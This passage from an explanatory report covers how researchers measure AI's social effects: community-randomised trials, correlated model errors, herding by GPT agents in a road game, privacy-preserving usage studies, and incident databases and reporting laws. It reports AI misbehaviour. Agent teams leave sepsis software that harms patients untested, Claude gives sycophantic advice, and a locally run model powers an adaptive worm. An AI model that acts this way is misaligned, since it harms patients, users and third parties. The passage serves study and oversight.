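| Applicants with the tool | Chance of a job with the tool | Chance without it | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.0% | 20 |
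| 10 | 36.4% | 18.2% | 20 |
| 50 | 26.7% | 13.3% | 20 |
| 90 | 21.1% | 10.5% | 20 |
| 100 | 20.0% | – | 20 |

A trial that gave the tool to half of the applicants would show a gain of 13.3 percentage points. If all 100 applicants then adopted it, none would be better off than before, and all might be paying a subscription. The tool would benefit society only if it also did something else, such as matching people to jobs that suited them better.

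To separate these effects, let Y(d, s) be the average outcome when a share s of the community uses the tool, where d is 1 for users and 0 for non-users. With half of the applicants using it:

- the trial measures Y(1, ½) − Y(0, ½) = 26.7 − 13.3, a gain of 13.3 points after rounding
- the spillover on non-users is Y(0, ½) − Y(0, 0) = 13.3 − 20, a loss of 6.7 points
- the effect of universal use is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 20 − 20, which is zero

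An ordinary trial cannot measure the second and third quantities because it has no community in which nobody uses the tool.

Spillovers can also make an individual effect look too small. When Zhao's participants stopped using AI and asked a colleague for help, the colleague also got some company, but the trial did not measure the colleague's loneliness. Most of the people around each participant could presumably keep asking chatbots. If a whole office stopped at once, its members might talk to one another much more than the effect of one person stopping would suggest, though they might also get tired of one another's questions.

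### Randomising whole communities

Economists address this by randomising the share of people treated in each community as well as who is treated. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), a study of job-search assistance for young, educated unemployed people in France. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent), then randomly selected which job seekers in each market would receive the offer.

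After eight months, job seekers assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gain was temporary, and it came partly from reducing the chances of job seekers without help, particularly in weak labour markets. Overall, the programme seems to have had very little net benefit, although a trial that compared only individuals would have made it look successful.

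None of the chatbot trials above used this design, but researchers could apply it to emotional dependence. They might offer students in 100 university residences money to give up chatbots for a term, varying the share who get the offer in each residence from none to all, and then ask every student how often they saw friends. Researchers could measure the spillover from the answers of students who kept using chatbots in residences where most others had given them up.

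Such a trial would be expensive. People in one residence resemble one another and share the same events, so each additional student there adds less information about the effect on whole residences. If m is the number of people in each community and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, N participants are worth only about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 residences of 200 students and a correlation of 0.05, the 20,000 participants would be worth about 1,800. If half of them received Zhao's $40 a week for ten weeks, the payments alone would come to $4 million.

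A government that takes the question seriously could afford that, but the experiment would still miss some effects, partly because students have friends in other residences and at home. A term is also too short to find out whether people who grew up with chatbots are worse at making friends, and no researcher can randomise a country's political culture.

### Shared mistakes in different AI systems

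Experiments can test whether AI systems fail independently or make the same mistakes, the two possibilities in the earlier example of five hiring screening tools. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared commercial systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets and looked for cases that every available system got wrong.

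They found that such cases were common enough to form a clear pattern. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom another system had already classified correctly. The average score could therefore rise while the people whom every system misclassified gained almost nothing.

Some overlap in failures is unavoidable, since a mumbled recording is hard for any speech recogniser. More variety among vendors will not fix failures of this kind, though the cause matters less to a person who mumbles and cannot get through to any company's telephone line.

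*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same provider or with the same architecture. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

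This weakens the hope that competition will provide independent second opinions. Kim and colleagues also tested models on screening CVs, where the effects of correlation matched the predictions of the theory of shared hiring algorithms. Both the test questions and the CV screening differ from real decisions, in which employers add their own instructions and people can overrule the model.

### When AI agents crowd together

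AI agents can do harm simply by all making the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 copies of a GPT model a commuting game with two identical roads. If n of N commuters take a road, the journey lasts

20 + 80n/N minutes

so everyone needs 60 minutes when the roads are equally busy.

Each day the agents received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. With the tip alone, the average journey took 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably follow the tip. About 96 per cent of the agents ended up on the same road, and the average journey rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, anyone on the busy road could have switched and arrived in 26 minutes. Hardly any did, even when the team extended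 the game to 100 rounds.

The agents often gave as a reason that others would switch. Each agent avoided the empty road because it expected a crowd there, so the road stayed empty. Claude and Gemini models shifted in the same direction but did not get stuck, so the size of the effect depends on the model. Even so, the result is experimental evidence for the kind of herding that Darius and colleagues could only describe in a scenario.

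Twelve groups of 20 people, by contrast, stayed close to an even split, with or without the warning. In another 24 groups, which mixed people and agents, traffic became less evenly split as the share of agents rose, and people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. The spillover benefited the people in this game, but in real traffic each slow agent might be driving somebody to work.

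Groups can do better when their members receive different information. In groups of 20 agents, the average journey took 65 minutes when only five agents received the warning and the rest received plain travel times, compared with 95 minutes when all 20 received the warning. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar result for groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. With a model called Sol, groups completed 5.1 jobs on average when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.3 when each saw a different one. The agents chose the more popular option about equally often in both cases, so the difference came from how those choices were distributed, as in the hiring example.

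### Teams of agents and diffused responsibility

Agents that work together towards one goal can also behave worse than one agent alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

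The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to either miss too many cases or overspend.

Teams caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's catch rate was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Neither a model's overall ability nor its result on one task predicted how a team would do on another.

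Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

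This is good evidence but not proof, because nobody randomised the three behaviours. The language model that labelled them also had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its labels. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The evidence on remedies is firmer because the researchers chose how to organise each team. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The best results came when the manager wrote down what safety required and one programmer served as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models may need different remedies.

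### Agents that serve different people

Most AI agents in a society will not belong to one team. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each act for a different user and have to share something, such as a clinic's calendar. It compared groups of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the settings, when the separate agents could message one another.

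| Setting and measure | Model | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget (share of best possible value) | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers share a release deadline (share of best possible value) | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Patients share a clinic calendar (urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked) | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
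| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request. Nine of the scenarios involved safety, such as one in which a person had to eat early because of medication. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes varied. In the computing task, larger groups contained more agents that did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of 16. Among the personal assistants, somebody almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed the order before the message arrived. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message one another and relied on shared patient notes.

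The remedies also differed between settings. Having a team lead helped with the computing budget. Clearer instructions raised the clinic result for Opus 5 from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's result. For the personal assistants, the researchers blocked any order until the agent had read its messages, then reran the cases that had failed. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these cases succeeded. This should be compared with the 46 per cent that succeeded when rerun without any change, because some of the original failures were due to chance.

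Paliskara and colleagues designed their scenarios to create conflict over scarce resources, so the results do not show how often real agents fail in this way. The coordinator is also a demanding standard, because nobody could put one agent in charge of every patient, shopper and programmer in a country, and any error by such an agent would affect all of them at once. As a remedy, a company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but agents that meet on a public booking site have no common employer to appoint one. The site's owner could still require the agents to read their messages.

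### Simulated societies

Some researchers use language models to stand in for people. Simulating a town costs far less than running a trial in 235 labour markets, and it doesn't put any participants at risk. These simulations are meant to show what people would do, which is a more ambitious aim than brainstorming risks with imaginary stakeholders, as described in an earlier section.

Researchers have done some checking at the level of individuals. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a standard social survey as each person. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as they matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

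That is impressive, but a simulation could reproduce people's survey answers about their neighbours and still be wrong about what happens when the neighbours meet. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 10,000 agents and 5 million interactions, and compared the outcomes with real findings on topics such as political polarisation and the effects of a basic income. The agreement is encouraging, but the findings may have been in the model's training data, so the results of an unpublished trial would be a better check.

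The commuting game directly compares groups of agents with groups of people. A planner who had simulated the town with GPT agents would have concluded that the warning was disastrous, but real people given the same warning spread almost evenly across the roads. Each agent's reasoning sounded plausible enough by itself, so the error came from their interaction. Ezaki and colleagues also note earlier findings that language models' economic choices vary less than people's, and in a game like this one, variety keeps traffic moving.

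The same experiment is much better evidence about a town where GPT agents really do choose the routes, because the agents are then the thing being studied. The main question is whether their instructions and surroundings match the real ones. Simulation is weaker evidence about emotional dependence, because a simulated user has no real free time or friendships for a chatbot to displace. If researchers program lonely agents to prefer chatbots, the simulation will show how that preference could spread through a network of friends, but evidence that the preference exists would still have to come from studying people. A simulation could still help researchers plan the trial in university residences. For example, if it showed that the interesting changes might happen between 50 and 75 per cent use, they could assign more residences to that range.

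## Usage records from deployed AI systems

Chatbot companies have records of what real users do, on a scale no trial could match. In June 2025, people sent about 2.6 billion messages a day to ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 900,000 people working eight hours a day. Many messages are also private, and some are distressing. Providers therefore have language models read them, and researchers see only totals and general descriptions.

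### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic's system of the same name for studying usage records works. Suppose a user writes, "My sister Priya hasn't spoken to me since her wedding in Leeds. Should I write to her?"

1. A language model summarises the conversation and leaves out private details. The result might be "The user wants advice on contacting an estranged relative."
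2. Clio turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called *k-means* then sorts them into k groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such systems, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example.
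4. A model looks at a sample from each remaining group and writes a label and a short description, again without private details. Priya's family might end up under "Advice on family estrangement".
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information. Clio arranges the rest under a few dozen broad headings for analysts to browse.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49 in 2024. To test its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, which are probably less messy than real ones. Clio put 94 per cent of the artificial conversations in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

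Clio's privacy protection seems good but has no mathematical guarantee. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final descriptions. But Clio produces free text, and it is hard to prove a limit on what that text can reveal about one person. Three of the five steps also rely on language models to leave out or catch private details, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards could fail together.

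These protections apply when Anthropic studies general usage. For safety investigations, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts being used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. The accounts turned out to be part of a coordinated spam operation, which a test of Claude's answers one conversation at a time would have missed because no single conversation broke the rules.

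Clio's minimum group size can hide rare harms. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 involves some new kind of harm. A sample of a million conversations would contain about ten of them. With a minimum of 50, Clio would discard those ten or absorb them into a larger group, even though a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 1,000 such cases daily. Analysts who know what they are looking for can have a model check every conversation for it and count the results. Clio's grouping is most useful for finding common patterns that nobody expected.

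### What people use chatbots for

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Earlier reports each drew on a single week of conversations, but for the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously over a period that included April and May. In the chat app and Cowork, an agent for longer tasks, personal use made up about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support and medical advice. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from a single week could therefore mislead about how often people discuss tax, or about loneliness if people feel it more at Christmas.

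About 93 per cent of the conversations produced something the user could take away, most often an explanation (17 per cent), a document or report (15 per cent) or guidance (11 per cent). How much people left to Claude depended on the product. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but one human message in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. As more work moves to agents, transcripts will contain less evidence of what users thought of the results.

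Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. Those who most often handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job security. This could be because delegation works well for them, or because optimists delegate more. The sample differs greatly from the general workforce. Only 12 per cent of respondents were women, and about 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US employees.

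OpenAI's users are a broader group. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the messages into categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later, so a forecast based only on work-related use would have missed most of the use.

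The sample excluded business accounts, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training. It also excluded anyone who gave their age as under 18. This exclusion is understandable on privacy grounds, but it removes the group whose emotional dependence many people worry about most.

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular publication. *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated on 26 October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and breaks them down by topic, country and age group. A regular series is more useful to an assessor than a single study because it can reveal a change while there is still time to respond. The data exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that they probably understate business and technical use.

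### Conversations that may undermine users' judgement

Anthropic's researchers and academic colleagues used the same privacy tools to look for a specific harm. *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines three ways in which a conversation could undermine someone's judgement:

- *Reality distortion*: the user could come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that the government is plotting against them.
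- *Value judgement distortion*: the user leaves moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for instance by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each measure. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three severe ratings, at 0.076 per cent, or about 1,100 conversations in the sample. The rates of severe ratings on the other two measures were between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent.

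Even the bottom of that range is a lot of cases. A rate of 1 in 10,000 over 100 million conversations is

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 cases.

*Who's in Charge?* uses 100 million conversations a day as a cautious figure for a large chatbot. At that volume, about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential for reality distortion. The number of people affected could be smaller, since 7,600 people having ten such conversations a day would account for all of them.

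The ratings measure *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. But 0.048 per cent of conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018 per cent contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say that they regretted it instantly. The researchers think both rates are probably too low, since most people who regret a message will not return to tell the chatbot.

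The risk was concentrated in personal conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for someone who uses Claude mainly to talk about their marriage.

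The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe cases became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The cause could be a change in Claude, in its users, in which users left ratings, or in how willing users were to talk about their problems. More worryingly, users gave a thumbs up to conversations with distortion potential more often than to the average conversation. A company that trained its model simply to please users could make the problem worse.

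### Rare cases and false alarms

When a harm is rare, even a good classifier can be wrong most of the time. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is a true case, and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations:

| | True cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |

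Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8 per cent. In general, if p is the share of true cases, s the share of them that the classifier catches, and f the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

A company that reported the flagged share as the rate of harm would report 1.1 per cent when the truth was 0.1 per cent. It could correct for this if it knew the classifier's error rates, with the estimate

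p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of harmless conversations and the company believed the figure was 1 per cent, the corrected estimate would be negative.

The classifier in *Who's in Charge?* must raise far fewer false alarms than this one, because it rated only 0.076 per cent of all conversations as severe for reality distortion. Even so, if it wrongly gave that rating to 1 harmless conversation in 2,000, about two-thirds of the severe ratings would be mistakes. Measuring an error rate that low takes many thousands of conversations labelled by people. The paper reports that over 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, that includes cases where the classifier rated a moderate conversation as severe.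 The 0.076 per cent figure is best read as a rough indication of scale.

### Signs of emotional reliance

Estimates of how often people turn to chatbots for emotional reasons vary with what researchers count. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) searched about 4.5 million conversations for those with an emotional or psychological purpose, including coaching and advice about other people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) looked more narrowly for signs that a user may be attached to ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations.

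| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations with an emotional or psychological purpose | 2.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations involving companionship or roleplay | under 0.5% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users with possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week | 0.15% |
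| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages with such signs | 0.03% |

These shares are much lower than public discussion might suggest. An earlier analysis of online posts ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, but Chatterji and colleagues think its sample was unrepresentative. That seems likely, because people rarely post about routine uses such as asking for a recipe. Small shares still matter, though, because ChatGPT has so many users. The news site Platformer calculated that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users was 1.2 million people.

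We can't tell from a weekly percentage whether the same people show signs of attachment every week. If they do, 1.2 million people may have a lasting problem. If the people were entirely different each week, about 62 million would show signs of attachment at some point in a year, most of them briefly. The two situations call for quite different responses. OpenAI cautions that cases this rare are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

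*Who's in Charge?* describes 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependency. About a quarter came from users whose human support was absent, estranged or rejected. Some worried about reaching their message limit or asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Users with strong emotional attachment most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. The records do not show whether these people had lost their friends before or after they began to rely on Claude.

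Anthropic's 2025 study found that people's messages became slightly more positive during supportive conversations. This is mildly reassuring, but someone could feel better after every conversation and still see less of their friends each month. Anthropic did not follow individual users over time, and says this makes emotional dependency difficult to study. Even with such data, Anthropic would have trouble establishing cause, as in the four-week chatbot trial, where heavy users did worse but nobody could tell whether the chatbot was responsible.

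Usage records can also reveal possible harm to people outside the conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a million conversations from March and April 2026. About 6 per cent of users in the sample asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with or praised the user too readily, in 9 per cent of these conversations and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. In some, it agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Much of the harm from that advice may fall on the partner, even if they have never used Claude.

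Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations of this kind, and Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship advice. Other things had also changed between the two models, so the training may not explain all of the improvement. Still, only the provider can easily find a fault in real use and then check whether the next model has it.

### Counting agent tools from outside

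Outsiders can learn something about AI use without company records. AI agents act through tools, small programs that let them search a database, edit a file or send an email. Many developers publish these tools openly, using a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

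A language model sorted the tools into those that only read information, those that help an agent reason, and those that change something outside the agent. Human experts agreed with its choice 81 per cent of the time. Stein estimated each type's popularity from download counts, which were available for 42,498 of the tools. Tools that change things rose from 27 per cent of downloads to 65 per cent over the 16 months. Most of these were for medium-stakes tasks such as editing files, but some could carry out financial transactions, and Stein tracked those in a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

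This evidence covers agents from many providers, and anyone can repeat the work without permission. It can give early warning. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own to their chatbots. It can also reveal changes that no provider would see in full. The share of new tool packages that programmers had created with AI help rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026, counting packages as AI-assisted only if they showed clear traces of that help.

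Downloads are only weak evidence of use, because a tool downloaded once may never be run or may be run a million times. The counts also miss tools built into chatbots and tools that companies keep private. Software development accounted for 90 per cent of downloads, partly because programmers are the people who download these tools. Stein's method is therefore better at tracking what agents are becoming able to do than at measuring what they have done, and it doesn't cover conversations.

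### What the records leave out

Each company's records cover only its own service, and usage differs widely between services. In Stein's comparison of published studies, computing and mathematical work accounted for 6.5 per cent of activity on Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and 51.7 per cent on Anthropic's service for developers in November 2025. Some of that gap comes from different dates and methods, but it would be unwise to treat either company's users as typical. No one can combine the records to follow a person across services, so someone who spends 90 minutes a day with each of three chatbots appears as three moderate users.

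The records also stop when the conversation does. If a user writes, "Thanks, I'll call my sister tonight," the company doesn't know whether the call took place. Anthropic notes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. Without knowing what people would have done otherwise, even a perfect count of conversations in which users express loneliness cannot show whether chatbots made people lonelier.

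Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and the developer then receives no records of its use. This is another gap in the data, and it probably matters more for emotional dependence than for most subjects. Claude's rules forbid sexual content, and romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1 per cent of its conversations in 2025. People who want that kind of relationship have good reason to use other systems, so the mainstream companies' figures may be lowest for the kinds of use that involve the strongest attachment.

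Finally, companies choose what to publish about themselves. Tamkin and colleagues say that providers face competitive pressure to keep usage data private even when releasing it would be in the public interest. OpenAI published its figures on attachment in an announcement that its latest model handled such conversations better. Anthropic, however, published the rising trend and the high user ratings in *Who's in Charge?*, although neither finding makes its product look good. That is a reason to take the study seriously, but outsiders without access to the data cannot check its counts or learn what other studies a company decided not to release. They can at least ask other providers for comparable studies, since the researchers published the instructions they gave their classifiers and any provider could run them on its own conversations.

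## Incident reports, complaints and public posts

If something goes badly wrong after a conversation with an AI ends, it may turn up in a newspaper, a lawsuit, a complaint to a regulator or a post on a public forum. Unlike one company's usage records, these sources cover every company's products, and they can include people who never used the AI that harmed them.

### Three collections of incidents

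The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it fits the definition of an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The editors do not establish that the AI was to blame. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the cause, the extent of the harm and the technical details of the system often remain uncertain.

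*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The 148 incidents added in the previous three months included 27 about scams and impersonation, 25 about political manipulation and 11 about chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. Most of the underlying reports come from the news. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, calls the database "a crowd-sourced repository of media reports on AI mishaps".

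The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has automated the work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process in which a commercial service first scans more than 150,000 news articles and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into *incidents*, where AI led to actual harm, *hazards*, where it plausibly could, and unrelated news. The models also classify each article separately, and the majority label is used. Finally, the software compares a summary of each new event with the ten most similar events already in the collection, and a language model decides whether to merge them.

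Merging articles works less well for long-running stories. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles may well appear as a separate event. If a teenager's death makes the news in March and the family sues in June, the monitor could count the death twice.

The third collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that a language model classifies them by cause, type of risk and severity. The team has spot-checked the results but has not yet validated them systematically.

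| Collection | Who sorts the reports | Total | Share from news reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | 1,618 (July 2026) | Most |
| OECD monitor | Language models | About 19,500 (December 2026) | All |
| MIT tracker | A language model | 1,600 | Same as the AI Incident Database |

The OECD's total is about 12 times that of the AI Incident Database, partly because it includes hazards. For example, the newest entry on the OECD site at the start of December was about a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse. The warning may be worth recording, but it described losses that had not yet happened.

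### Why a rising count does not show rising risk

The number of recorded incidents has grown quickly. Booth reports that it rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. To see how little this says about the danger of using AI, write the count as

C = N × h × r

where N is the number of uses, h is the number of incidents per use, and r is the share of incidents that reach the list. Suppose that use triples, AI becomes half as dangerous per use, and journalists become twice as likely to cover an incident. The count then triples (3 × ½ × 2), although each use is safer than before. Society is still worse off in this example, since total harm has risen by half. But the list alone can't distinguish this from a case in which the harm itself tripled.

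The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in February 2026, sorted coverage into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of attention, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. Neither trend is good evidence of whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous. The share would also fall if the media published many more articles about other AI topics, such as share prices.

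Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's list concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local press. This preserved cases that the international media had missed, but Atherton says such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs in a place.

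Definitions also change. The OECD replaced its older classification software with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling its earlier entries to match. Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. The AI Incident Database assigns one incident number to a scam that used a fake picture of one family's missing puppy and one to Discord's reported wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users.

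### Estimating what two lists both miss

The overlap calculation described earlier for lists of possible risks also works for incidents. If one list has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear on both, the estimated total is

300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000.

Together the lists contain 440 different incidents, so about 560 are on neither.

This fails when both lists are compiled from the same newspapers. Suppose there are 2,000 incidents and the press covers 500 of them. One list includes 300 of those 500 and the other includes 200, independently of each other, so we would expect 120 to appear on both. The estimate is then 300 × 200 / 120 = 500, which is the number of incidents in the newspapers and omits the other 1,500.

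Using the MIT tracker gives an absurd result. All of its 1,600 incidents are also in the AI Incident Database, so the formula gives 1,618 × 1,600 / 1,600 = 1,618, and the database appears to have missed nothing. The total can also be too high. If one list records an event as a lawsuit and the other as a suicide, a careless comparison will miss the match.

A second list would be more useful if it came from sources journalists don't use, such as helpline calls or complaints to a consumer agency. The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. Court cases would help only partly because the press already reports many of them, but it may never have reported a complaint about a wrongly refused benefit.

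### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report could also reveal incidents that never make the news. Three laws now impose one, and each sets a different threshold for how serious an incident must be.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | 2 August 2026 |
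| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, with the same computing threshold | Safety incidents involving those models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The European start date is less firm than it looks. Article 73 depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those by more than a year. (Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55.)

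SB 53 sets a very high bar for what counts as a critical incident. The category includes a catastrophe, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also includes loss of control or theft of a model that results in death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Members of the public can also report these incidents to the state, which is sensible, but most people will never witness one.

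Emotional dependence would rarely qualify under any of these laws. A companion chatbot usually falls outside the EU's high-risk categories. Even if it were classed as high-risk, its provider would have nothing to report when a user gradually stopped seeing friends, unless the user came to serious harm and the provider found a likely link to the chatbot.

### The case for reporting beyond frontier models

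Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act is an important step but covers too few systems. The law identifies frontier models by the resources needed to train them. Matias and Zhang would instead consider how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. In their most worrying example, a June 2026 experiment, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

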